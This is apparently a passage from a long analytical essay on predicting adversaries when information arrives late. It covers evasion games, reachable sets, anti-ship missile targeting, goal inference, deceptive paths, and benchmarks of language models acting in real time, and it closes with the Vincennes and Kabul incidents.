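A predictor can exploit such habits without understanding the person. In the early 1950s, the engineers David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine at Bell Laboratories that played matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. Shannon's machine recorded whether its opponent switched or repeated a choice after winning or losing. If the opponent had behaved the same way twice in a similar situation, the machine predicted the same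 behaviour again. The machines won more than half their games against people, whereas random play would have held them to half over time.

Experience helps people randomize, though not always enough. In 2001 the economists Mark Walker and John Wooders published a study of serves in top-level tennis matches. Serves to the left and right won about equally often, as game theory requires, but the players switched sides too often for their choices to be random. Two years later Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found no such pattern in the penalty kicks of professional footballers. Penalties are usually days or weeks apart, so a player may find it easier to ignore the last one. An evading captain makes his choices in quick succession, so his situation is closer to the tennis player's.

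In the two-move game, the captain should turn less than half the time, so turning too often is especially dangerous. If he turns 60% of the time, regardless of his earlier moves, he is back at the same point after two moves with probability 0.6, so the crew can raise their chance of a hit from 0.382 to 0.6 by bombing his present position. Turning too rarely is also dangerous, because a captain who turns a quarter of the time goes straight for both moves with probability 0.56.

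The crew needs data here to detect the habit before exploiting it. Larger deviations from the ideal turning rate of 38% can be detected sooner and give the crew a greater advantage. A rate of 60% differs from the ideal by about two standard errors after 20 moves, so a fairly short recording would reveal it. A rate of 45% would take about 200 moves to detect with the same confidence, and would raise the crew's chance only to 0.45.

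A crew who abandon their near-optimal strategy to exploit a captain's apparent habit lose that strategy's guarantee. If he turns often and they respond by always bombing his present position, they will never hit him once he notices and stops turning. He could even turn often on purpose for a while to encourage them to bomb there.

The captain can avoid most of these problems by tossing three coins before each move and turning on three of the eight possible outcomes, chosen in advance. His turning probability is then 0.375, and the crew's best chance is 0.391, less than one percentage point above the value of the game. A computer can do better still. The observer therefore shouldn't rely on human failure to randomise, particularly if the evader is a machine or follows instructions from one.

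Finding the right probabilities is also difficult. Washburn warned in 1971 that intuition would be "a fallible guide" in these games, because attacks from a distance with a long delay are rare in nature. The best rule for a ship depends on the lag and the number of bombs, so advice to "move at random" is not enough. Longer lags may also require more memory than a person can easily manage. In *Gleason's Game* (Ferguson and Shapley), where both players see each other's moves late, no strategy that uses only a limited number of past moves can be optimal.

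### Evaders with somewhere to go

So far the captain has wanted only to avoid the bomb, and turning has carried no penalty. Most real evaders also have to reach a destination. A ship that follows the optimal two-move rule goes left and right equally often, so it makes little progress. After 100 moves it is typically about 13 points from where it started, while a ship on a straight course would be 100 points away.

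Suppose the captain must average half his full speed to the right. If his rule depends only on his last move, his best option is to go right three times in four. The probability that two moves take him two steps to the right is then 0.56, so the crew's chance of a hit rises from 0.38 to 0.56. Their chance is 0.44 if he must average a quarter of full speed, and a hit is certain if he must average full speed, because he cannot turn.

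Turning may also use fuel, slow the ship or make it easier to see. Any of these effects would give the captain a reason to turn less often than the optimal rule requires, making a straight course more likely. A real ship also cannot reverse direction instantly, so some moves that the game allows are impossible.

Garnaev (1990), in *Discrete game on a line with information delays*, derived the best strategies for both sides in a game where a gunner tries to hit a target before it reaches a bunker. Needing to reach shelter limits the target's movement, and the limit matters more the sooner the target has to arrive. In the ship's case, having to make half speed towards a known destination raises the crew's chance by 18 percentage points, compared with five points for watching the ship indefinitely instead of seeing it once.

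## How far the target can have moved during the delay

The ship in Isaacs's game can be in only three places after two moves, but a real vehicle could be anywhere in a continuous region. Its *reachable set* is the set of states it could be in now, given its last known state and its physical limits. A Kalman filter's covariance instead describes how far the vehicle is likely to be from its predicted state if it moves as the filter's model assumes.

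If the driver of the abstract vehicle holds an acceleration a in any one direction for τ seconds, the vehicle ends up ½aτ² from the point that straight-line extrapolation gives. This is the furthest it can get from that point without accelerating harder than a. The table compares this distance, at the vehicle's limit of 3 m/s², with the standard deviation of the earlier filter with q = 1 m²/s³.

| Delay | Filter's standard deviation | Largest possible departure | Ratio |
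|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5.6 m | 6 m | 1.1 |
| 5 s | 9.6 m | 37.5 m | 3.9 |
| 10 s | 21 m | 150 m | 7.0 |

In the 10-second case, the driver could brake as hard as possible and then accelerate just as hard in reverse, which would bring him back to where the sensor saw him, travelling at full speed in the opposite direction. The ratio grows with the delay because a driver's deliberate accelerations, unlike the random ones the filter assumes, need not cancel out.

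Whether an observer needs the predicted position or the whole reachable set depends on the decision. An observer with a single camera should usually point it near the predicted position, because most drivers keep driving as they were. But the whole reachable set is needed to be sure that the vehicle has not yet reached a gate.

The set is accurate only if the limits used to calculate it are accurate. If the vehicle can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it can be 62.5 metres from its predicted position after 5 seconds, well outside the calculated circle. Errors in the last known position and velocity also widen the set, while other limits make it smaller. The abstract vehicle's top speed is 15 metres per second, so after 10 seconds it must also be within 150 metres of where the sensor saw it. That second circle covers only 39% of the circle around the predicted position. After 20 seconds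 the vehicle could be 300 metres ahead of the sighting but only 150 metres behind it, because a driver who reverses as hard as possible needs the first 10 seconds to return to the point of the sighting.

### Roads, fuel and a destination

As the delay τ grows to minutes or hours, the time a target loses in reversing direction matters less. A target that can move freely at speed v could be almost anywhere within a circle of radius vτ around its last observed position. The circle's area is π(vτ)², so doubling the delay quadruples the area to search.

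| Time since the sighting | Ship at 15 knots | Vehicle at 54 km/h on open ground | Same vehicle on a single road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.7 km² | 2.5 km² | 1.8 km |
| 10 minutes | 67 km² | 254 km² | 18 km |
| 1 hour | 2,420 km² | 9,160 km² | 108 km |
| 3 hours | 21,800 km² | 82,400 km² | 324 km |

The vehicle can reach as large an area in 31 minutes as the ship can in an hour. On a road without turnings, the search covers a length instead of an area, and doubling the delay only doubles that length. A dense grid of streets falls between these cases. Because the vehicle has to follow the streets, it can reach a diamond with 64% of the area of the circle it could reach by driving straight in any direction, and only the streets inside the diamond need searching.

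*R2PS* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tracks the set of junctions an evader could have reached on a street network. After the simulated pursuers lose sight of the evader, they keep a list of every junction where it could be. At each step they add all the neighbouring junctions and remove any they can see are empty. A search that finds nothing still helps, provided the searchers would have seen the evader if it had been there. Without any such observations, the list on a square grid grows from one junction to 13 after two steps and 221 after ten, compared with 21 after ten steps on a single road.

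The pursuers can plan for the worst junction on the list, or they can give each junction a probability and plan for the average. Lu and colleagues don't assume that the pursuers know the evader's habits, so by default they treat all its possible next steps as equally likely. They found that averaging helped the pursuit when the evader stayed out of sight, especially when the list was long. This is probably because once the evader could be almost anywhere, the worst case hardly changes whatever the pursuers do.

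A destination shrinks the set much more than streets do. Suppose the driver must reach a depot 40 kilometres away within an hour. After half an hour, the vehicle is within 27 kilometres of the sighting, and to arrive on time it must also be within 27 kilometres of the depot. These two conditions leave about 350 square kilometres, compared with 2,290 for the first alone. A fuel shortage has a similar effect because it limits how far the vehicle can still travel.

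The smaller region is less reliable than the one set by the vehicle's top speed, because the driver can abandon his errand. The vehicle may also be outside the smaller region if the observer has guessed the wrong depot or deadline.

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

Naval officers call the region that a ship could have reached since its last sighting the *area of uncertainty*. CIMSEC (2024), a forum on naval affairs, uses the example of a warship that has moved at 30 knots for three hours. The ship could be anywhere within 90 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 87,000 square kilometres. (CIMSEC's draft text gives 42,000 square miles, which is too high; the correct figure is nearer 34,000.)

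The first sighting also has an error, so an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) gives the radius of the search circle as the initial error plus the target's estimated speed multiplied by the age of the report. The initial error in its example, 100 miles, is a *circular error probable*, the distance within which half of all position reports fall. The ship could therefore be outside the circle even if the estimate of its speed is right.

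The US Navy faced this problem with the Tomahawk, a cruise missile it began developing in the early 1970s to attack ships far beyond the horizon. The anti-ship version had a range of 460 kilometres, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute. No ship's own radar could detect another ship that far away, so the crew had to rely on reports from elsewhere.

American satellites were already collecting such reports. The Space Review describes a mission launched in 1967 that tracked Soviet warships in the Mediterranean. The satellite relayed intercepted signals directly to the ground, so the data were current, whereas others of its kind recorded them. *Before and After OUTLAW SHARK*, by Hess and Holland, recounts a 1972 trial in which the information still reached an aircraft carrier so late that it was useful only for analysis after the exercise. In 1976 Congress gave the Navy a year to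 produce a plan for targeting the missile or risk losing its funding.

According to Holland in *OUTLAW SHARK*, the Navy's next series of trials, Outlaw Shark, was the first successful use of several systems together to target a ship beyond the range of the shooter's own sensors. Operators could combine reports from satellites, aircraft and underwater listening posts into usable tracks. But Hess and Holland write that the exercises of the 1970s and early 1980s showed existing systems were inadequate for firing at such distances. Reports typically took 20 minutes or more to arrive, and new ones came only once or twice an hour. The sensors also missed some of the other ships near the target, and the missile might have homed in on one of them by mistake.

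These figures give a rough prediction horizon, which is the age of the newest report plus the missile's flight time. The missile flew at about 500 knots, according to the 1985 article, so a flight to its full range took half an hour. With a new report every half hour, the newest one was between 20 and 50 minutes old, which made the horizon 50 to 80 minutes. With hourly reports it could reach 110 minutes. A ship at 30 knots covers 46 kilometres in 50 minutes and 102 kilometres in 110, so the area of uncertainty was between about 6,700 and 32,600 square kilometres. If the sea held one other ship per 1,000 square kilometres, the smaller area would contain about seven and the larger about 33. The missile had a radar for finding a ship at the end of its flight, but that ship might not be the target. Even from only a few miles away, British warships trained their guns on an American coastguard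 cutter during the battle with the *Bismarck* in 1941, according to the same article.

The anti-ship Tomahawk entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. By 1994 the Navy had removed it from all its warships, and it later converted the missiles to another version. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the Tomahawk, the fleet could not identify and target ships several hundred miles away at the time, and a fast ship could move a long way while such a slow missile was in flight.

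However, late reports cannot fully explain why the Navy gave up the anti-ship Tomahawk, because it had largely solved that problem some years earlier. According to Hess and Holland, a new satellite system cut the delay to seconds in the later 1980s and reported all surface ships, including neutral ones. By the time the Navy had installed the system's receivers throughout the fleet, Soviet warships were going to sea much less, which left the missile with fewer targets, and most Tomahawks had become land-attack missiles.

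Even if a report arrived instantly, the missile still had to fly for half an hour, during which a 30-knot ship can reach any point in an area of 2,420 square kilometres. Reducing that area requires a faster missile or new information during the flight. In January 2015 the Navy and the manufacturer, Raytheon, tested the second approach. C4ISRNet's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015) reports that a surveillance aircraft supplied the target's current position while a newer Tomahawk was in the air, and the missile hit a moving ship.

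### Finding ships by satellite

There are many more satellites now, and people publicly disagree about whether a large warship can still hide at sea. MizarVision, a Chinese start-up, published satellite pictures of two American aircraft carriers near the Middle East. According to FlightGlobal, the company says satellites "continuously tracked" one of them, the *Gerald R. Ford*, after it left port in Crete. It also used public flight-tracking data to follow a Navy patrol aircraft to the waters where the other, the *Abraham Lincoln*, was operating. To Vima reports that the company kept posting the carriers' supposed locations after the war with Iran began in 2026.

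In March the French newspaper Le Monde located the carrier *Charles de Gaulle* using a crew member's jog round the deck, recorded on a public fitness app. The recording put the ship north-west of Cyprus, according to Euronews (2026), and a satellite picture from the same day showed it there. This narrowed the search area from a large part of the Mediterranean to a few kilometres. France had not kept the deployment secret, as Newsday points out, and the carrier's commander had briefed journalists by video from on board.

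These cases show that outsiders can find a carrier that is making little effort to hide, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could find one quickly enough to attack it. A series of pictures amounts to continuous tracking only if the gaps are short. Within three hours of a picture, a 30-knot ship could be anywhere in CIMSEC's 87,000 square kilometres, and within a day it could be 1,330 kilometres away. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on warships, the attacker must get a weapon near the ship before the area the ship could be in outgrows the area the weapon can search. The blog adds that a position goes out of date faster if the crew know the enemy has it.

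Sandboxx's *Long-distance targeting is much harder than people think* applies the same reasoning to China's long-range missiles. It notes that even at five times the speed of sound, a missile takes around 15 minutes to cover a thousand miles, and the ship keeps moving. In that time the ship can reach an area of only about 600 square kilometres, a quarter of what it could reach during the old Tomahawk's half-hour flight over a much shorter distance. Because this area grows with the square of time, fast missiles weaken the sceptics' argument considerably. The rest of the delay remains uncertain, because the public record gives no reliable figures for how often satellites pass, how long someone takes to recognise the ship in the data, or how long the decision takes. Albon and Losey (2025), in *Defense officials advocate for diverse target-tracking architecture*, report that in May 2025 American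 officials wanted to track moving targets with both aircraft and satellites, rather than satellites alone, until the Pentagon had settled on a design.

Satellite companies can also impose a delay on purpose. Planet Labs, which photographs most of the Earth's land once a day, began holding back its pictures of the Gulf region for four days on 6 March 2026 and extended the delay to 14 days on 11 March, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. It wanted to stop adversaries from using the pictures to target allied forces. A delay of a few hours would have made a picture of a ship at sea nearly useless for targeting. An airbase is still in the same place after 14 days, although its aircraft may have moved.

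If one company holds back its images, this works only if others do not sell similar ones. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, cites an analyst who says the resolution of MizarVision's images matches that of American and European satellites. MizarVision says it uses both Western and Chinese commercial sources, but it has not identified the source of particular images.

Deception can put the reachable set in the wrong place. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* mentions inflatable tanks, bomber silhouettes painted on runways and pictures altered with AI. If the last sighting was of a decoy, the observer draws the set around the decoy's position, and the real target may be outside it from the start, even if the observer has allowed carefully for speed and delay.

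### Pursuit when the defender sees late

The reachable set also determines what a pursuer with old information can guarantee. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines a continuous pursuit game, in which the players choose a direction and speed at every instant. An attacker tries to enter a protected zone, and a faster defender tries to catch it first. The attacker sees everything as it happens, while the defender sees the attacker's position τ seconds late. Both know τ.

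Without a delay, the attacker can safely reach any point that it can get to before the defender comes within capture distance. If the point is d_A from the attacker and d_D from the defender, their top speeds are v_A and v_D, and the defender can catch the attacker from a distance r, the condition is:

d_A/v_A ≤ (d_D − r)/v_D

With a delay, the defender stays still for the first τ seconds because it has no information about the attacker. By then the attacker could be anywhere in a circle of radius v_Aτ. An ordinary game without delay could start from each point in that circle, and the attacker can choose the point that suits it best. The region it can safely reach is everything it could win from any of them, which gives:

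d_A/v_A − τ ≤ (d_D − r)/v_D

The delay thus gives the attacker a head start of τ seconds. If this larger region touches the protected zone, the attacker can enter the zone whatever the defender does. Otherwise the defender can always catch the attacker outside it, and the attacker's best point is the one in the region closest to the zone.

In the first simulation, the defender moves at speed 1 and the attacker at 0.5, with a delay of 0.2 and a capture distance of 0.2, all in arbitrary units. When both play optimally, the defender catches the attacker 1.34 from the zone. If the defender instead always heads for the attacker's last seen position, the attacker gets within 1.26 of the zone. If the attacker heads straight for the zone against an optimal defender, it gets no closer than 1.39.

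The simulation does not include a defender without delay, but the formula implies that the attacker would get no closer than 1.45 against one. The delay of 0.2 enlarges the region the attacker can safely reach by about 60%. A delay approaching 0.4 would let the attacker get to about 1.22. Each increase in the delay brings the attacker closer to the zone by slightly more than the distance it travels in the added time.

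The delay cannot go above 0.4 in this example, because Zhao and colleagues assume that the capture distance is larger than v_Aτ, the distance the attacker can travel during the delay. Without this assumption, the defender can reach the place where the attacker was τ seconds ago, still be too far away to catch it, and keep following its old position forever. A pursuer who sees the abstract vehicle 2 seconds late would need a capture distance of more than 30 metres to be certain of catching it, however fast the pursuer moved.

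This limits what the pursuer can be certain of, but it may still succeed by guessing, as the bomber's crew can. Whether the pursuer's and evader's best guarantees coincide depends on the strategies they may use. Schreuer (1975), in *Stochastic pursuit-evasion games with information lag. I. Perfect observation*, studied a pursuer who sees the evader late, tries to keep the mean square distance small and may use only weighted sums of past positions. That game has no value, because the smallest mean square distance the pursuer can guarantee is larger than the largest the evader can enforce.

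In the 2026 game, the delay also makes the defender predictable to an attacker who knows its strategy. The defender's movements over the next τ seconds depend only on positions that the attacker has already passed through, so the attacker can calculate where the defender will be τ seconds from now. Shinar and Glizer (2001) similarly assumed that the evader knew both the pursuer's delay and its strategy. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker could learn the delay from the specifications of standard equipment or by reconnaissance. If the attacker's estimate is wrong, its advantage should be smaller.

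A second defender adds little if its information is very old. In another simulation, a defender with a delay of 0.3 keeps the attacker 0.936 from the zone alone. Another with a delay of 0.9 keeps it only 0.800 away alone, despite having a larger capture distance. Together they keep it 0.945 away, 1% farther than the first does alone. The defenders also start from different positions, so the delay doesn't account for the whole difference.

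In the last simulation, three defenders face three attackers, and one attacker gets through. That attacker starts so close to the zone that even the formula without delay predicts it will get in, so the delay isn't needed to explain the result.

All these players can turn instantly and move over open ground. Obstacles would shrink the attacker's reachable set, but they can also make the attacker harder to contain. *Dominance Regions of Pursuit-evasion Games in Non-anticipative Information Patterns* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a faster pursuer on open ground can always catch an evader before it leaves the region it could initially reach before the pursuer. The paper then gives an example with obstacles in which no pursuer can guarantee this without knowing the evader's future moves. In both cases, the pursuer has no information delay.

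The assumption of a constant, known delay is also optimistic. Mudrik and Oshman (2026), in *Comprehensive Approach to Directly Addressing Estimation Delays in Stochastic Guidance*, find that the time a tracker takes to recognise an abrupt turn can by itself make an interceptor miss. This time adds to any delay in the sensor or the link, and it varies during the encounter because the target decides when to turn.

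## Predicting an adversary's actions and intentions

A reachable set shows where an adversary could be, but not which part to search first. Knowing what the adversary wants would help the observer decide, but goals are harder to observe than positions.

Suppose a van is driving towards the gate of a military base. Its position in five seconds depends mostly on its speed and course. Habits and rules help to predict whether the driver will stop at the gate, because most drivers do. His route and speed may not reveal his purpose, since a driver bringing bread might take the same route at the same speed as one bringing a bomb. The next report will show whether a predicted position was right, but even hundreds of accurate position reports may not expose a mistaken belief about the driver's purpose.

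### Inferring a goal from movement

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible goal after an observed movement:

P(goal | movement) = P(movement | goal) × P(goal) / (the sum of the same product over all goals)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of a goal before the observer sees any movement. *Bayesian Intent Prediction in Object Tracking Using Bridging Distributions* (2015) applies Bayes' rule to tracked objects and takes the prior from context or past data. Kalman filters calculate how well each destination explains the track, and the probabilities change with every report, much as an IMM reweights its motion models.

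Most methods estimate how likely a movement is for each goal by assuming that people avoid needless effort. As *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) explains, a goal becomes less likely if the person is not taking the shortest path to it. Ramírez and Geffner turned this idea into a formula in 2010. According to *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020), they compared the plan requiring the least effort that includes all the observed actions with the one requiring the least effort that leaves out at least one of them.

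Suppose a driver heads north on a road that ends at an east–west street. The base's gate is several blocks east, and a market is several blocks west. A block in the wrong direction adds two blocks to the journey, one out and one back. If each extra block halves the chance that a driver chooses a route, he moves towards his destination with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The table shows the probability that he is going to the gate, for two priors.

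| Latest movement | Prior of 0.5 | Prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| North, before the junction | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One block east | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| A second block east | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| One block back west | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Driving north doesn't change the probability of either destination, because drivers must go north to reach either one. If the gate's prior probability is 0.1, the driver has to go two blocks east before the gate becomes the likelier destination.

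If reports arrive two blocks late, the driver is two blocks east while the observer still has only the prior. But evidence about a goal usually stays useful for longer than evidence about a position. Ten minutes after a sighting, the driver is probably still on the same errand, but the reported position is of little use.

The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. If the driver is going to a bakery beside the gate, the calculation still gives the gate a probability of 0.94, because the market is the only other goal considered. This is less of a problem in traffic, where the road layout limits the possible goals. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) generates possible goals from a vehicle's location and the roads around it, and gives any goal the vehicle cannot reach a probability of zero.

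*WoRD* (2026), a method for inferring goals from noisy observations, assumes that the observer knows every possible goal and that the person moves as they would if nobody were watching. An adversary can break the first assumption by choosing a target the observer has not thought of, and the second by moving so as to mislead. *WoRD* also warns against settling on one goal while several still fit the evidence, because the observer may then be wrong without being able to tell.

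### Learned models of movement

Most research on learned prediction of movement comes from work on self-driving cars. A neural network typically receives the last few seconds of each road user's track, along with a map and the positions of others nearby. It produces several possible paths for the next few seconds, often with a probability for each. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between these paths and what the road user actually did. The network can learn that drivers slow down before a sharp bend, without anyone writing that rule.

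*SAIL* (2026), a paper on predicting rare traffic behaviour, uses three standard scores:

- minADE: the average distance between the true path and the closest predicted path
- minFDE: the distance between the true end point and the closest predicted end point
- miss rate: the share of cases in which no predicted path ends within a set distance of the true end point, usually 2 metres

All three score the network on its most accurate path, even if it gave that path a low probability. Suppose a network predicts five possible paths, in which the vehicle holds its course, brakes, speeds up, swerves left or swerves right. If the vehicle brakes hard, the final error is near zero, even if the network gave braking a probability of only 2%. Someone pointing a camera has to choose one path in advance. If they choose the most likely one, straight on, they will be 6 metres off after 2 seconds.

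A network with a low average error can also fail badly in rare cases. If its error is 0.5 metres for the 95 vehicles in 100 that hold their course and 6 metres for the five that brake hard, its average error is under 0.8 metres. An adversary who always brakes hard raises the average to 6 metres, although the network hasn't changed.

Researchers know that rare cases are a problem. *AMD* (2025) explains that driving datasets contain plenty of ordinary behaviour but few abrupt manoeuvres or encounters with erratic road users, so models predict these rare events badly. *SAIL* reports results separately for the 1% to 5% of cases with the largest errors. *AMD* criticises earlier work for using a model's own errors to identify rare cases, because different models fail on different cases. But a model's own worst cases are the important ones for someone facing an adversary, because an adversary who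 discovers them can repeat them.

More recordings of rare manoeuvres would help a model predict ordinary traffic, but they would help less when conditions change. In a war, drivers may avoid main roads, travel without lights or cross fields, and training data from peacetime streets contain few examples of this. *WoRD* avoids the problem by assuming that the observer trains in the place where it will work, and that obstacles and passages there do not change.

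Recordings help least with people who change their behaviour because they expect someone to predict it. They may move at random, like the captain in the evasion games, or fake a habit.

### Deceptive movement

The driver bound for the gate can exploit the observer's assumption that people take short routes. If he first goes one block west, the probability the observer assigns to the gate falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and his journey grows by two blocks. If he goes two blocks west, the probability falls to 0.06 and his journey grows by four blocks. To plan such a route, he needs to know how the observer reasons. The observer in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) expects people to follow roughly the most efficient path, and one setting determines how much inefficiency it expects.

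An observer who suspects a feint can allow for it, but honest movements then become less informative too. If he thinks that half of the drivers bound for the gate start by going west, a block west reduces the gate's probability to 0.43 instead of 0.2, and a block east raises it to 0.67 instead of 0.8.

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), participants saw part of a path and judged which of several destinations was the true one. Some paths were direct, and others came from programs designed to hide the destination. After a quarter of the path, participants did little better than chance, about one in three with three destinations and one in five with five. This is weak evidence that deception works, because at that stage even the direct paths misled participants on average.

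After three quarters of the path, the deceptive routes still misled participants, although they no longer deceived a goal-recognition program on average. Deception also worked better with five destinations than with three, since there were more false destinations to suggest. The paper acknowledges that the deceptive routes may be too long to be worthwhile, and an adversary with a deadline can add less distance to mislead an observer.

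An observer who watches many journeys may learn to recognise a feint that worked the first time. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) address the problem of continuing to mislead such an observer.

### Language models that must act in time

Reasoning about an adversary's goal takes time, which lengthens the prediction horizon. This matters for language models that write long chains of reasoning before they act. Zheng et al. (2025) point out in *Reflex First, Reflect Later* that simulators often pause while a model runs, which makes slow planners look better than they are. In their simulated rescue tasks, the scene keeps advancing for as long as the model takes to choose an action.

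*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on six types of game, including Snake, Tetris and Mario. GPT-6.1-sol, which reasons at length, took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, which picks from a list of actions, took about half a second. When the games paused during each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six. When they kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. A vehicle moving at about 15 metres per second would travel 285 metres during one of GPT-6.1-sol's responses and 8 metres during one of Jev's.

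Pan and colleagues call the time from an observation to the resulting action the "action age". In a game where actions take effect immediately, this is the prediction horizon. Even a short delay can cause a failure. In one of their examples, a game of Snake, turning left was safe when Jev saw the board, but Jev took 0.82 seconds to respond and the snake moved every 0.67 seconds. The snake moved down one square before turning left into a fatal obstacle.

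*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop on 50 game and web tasks. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped for them, but only 14% and 24% when it ran. In the games, human players succeeded 72% of the time and the best model 31.7%. The humans acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On web tasks, which involved detailed instructions, the best model easily beat the humans.

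With the clock stopped, longer reasoning helped all six models that Tang and colleagues compared. With the clock running, longer reasoning lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16% to 8% and raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's from 6% to 8%. These differences amount to four tasks and one task out of 50, so they show little about either model. A second test removed differences in computer speed by counting every 64 tokens (word fragments) a model wrote as one second. Longer reasoning then reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. The best amount of reasoning evidently depends on the model as well as the task.

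Speed alone isn't enough either. No model in Pan and colleagues' live games averaged more than 16.62 points. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested a fast agent that answered within each step of a game and a slow one that planned over several steps. The fast agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The slow agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time per step shrank to an eighth, because it followed plans based on outdated information about the game.

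Wen and colleagues then ran both kinds of reasoning at once. A slow model plans from an old observation while a fast one chooses each action from the newest observation, reading whatever the slow model has written so far. The pair scored 0.58 under the time pressure that reduced the slow agent alone to 0.05. It works because much of a long-term plan stays useful after the details have changed.

Models can also learn to act while the clock is running. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play Frogger and Snake. A model trained on paused games lost at least 97% of its reward at the highest speed. In Snake at that speed, training on running games raised the score from 0.02 to 0.55. Giving the model new observations while it was still reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the game's speed during training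 raised it to 0.85. At a quarter of the highest speed, the new observations helped much more, raising the score from 0.56 to 0.94, probably because the model had time to use them. On an unfamiliar Snake task, the fully trained model scored only 0.60 at the highest speed.

The cars in Frogger and the food in Snake do not exploit the player's delay. An adversary who knew that a model needed 19 seconds to respond could change course after the model had started reasoning, so these results may overstate how well such models would do against an adversary.

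### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's computer recordings. The recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off, stayed in its assigned airway and transmitted a civilian identification code.

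The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship's radar detected it almost at once, from 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, two missiles hit the airliner.

The crew's first mistake was misidentifying the airliner. The ship's equipment could request an aircraft's code, but it received replies only from a limited region. An operator selected the airliner as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the region stayed over Bandar Abbas instead of following the aircraft. The equipment then picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator attributed it to the airliner. In tracking terms, this was a data association error, because a genuine signal was assigned to the wrong track.

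The crew already had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before. After the F-14 report, a petty officer repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what they expect. The inquiry also considered a simpler explanation, that he read out the aircraft's distance, which was falling, and his listeners took it for height.

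When the first missile left the ship, the recordings showed the airliner at 12,950 feet and 385 knots. The ship later reported that it had been at 7,800 feet and 445 knots, and descending. The airliner passed through about 7,800 feet half a minute after the missile hit, as it fell. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

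The ship's computer held the correct height throughout, so late data cannot explain these errors. The crew had very little time. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat, and only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He was also directing the gun battle, and the large screens in front of him could not show height. But the officer advising him on air threats had a display that showed it, and according to General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, a quick look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

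Another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Some of the crew thought it was a civilian flight, and the captain judged it no threat. His situation differed from that of the Vincennes, because the Sides was about 18 miles away and he based his judgment partly on how far from his own ship the aircraft would pass. Still, it shows that people could judge the aircraft correctly in the time available.

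The senior officers disagreed about whether correct information would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer, and Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been decisive. Crowe doubted that correct information would have saved it, and argued that an attacker could also use a civilian code or fly in an airway, and could attack from the airliner's true height.

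Crowe's argument is sound for each clue separately, but the clues are stronger evidence together than he allowed. Five independent clues, each twice as likely to come from an airliner as from an attacker, together multiply the odds of an airliner by 32. The clues would be weaker evidence against an attacker imitating an airliner, because he would produce several of them at once. The aircraft's failure to answer repeated radio warnings also suggested an attacker, although the inquiry thought the pilot was probably too busy to be listening on that frequency.

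Expectation and mistaken identification were therefore the main faults, and the lack of time made them harder to correct. The inquiry's recommendations included a way to make the listening region follow the selected aircraft and an option to show altitude on the large screens.

### Kabul, 2021

The observers in Kabul had hours to watch their target. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, an American drone strike killed the Afghan aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people for the official inquiry, including 22 who were directly involved in the strike. His report is classified, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises it.

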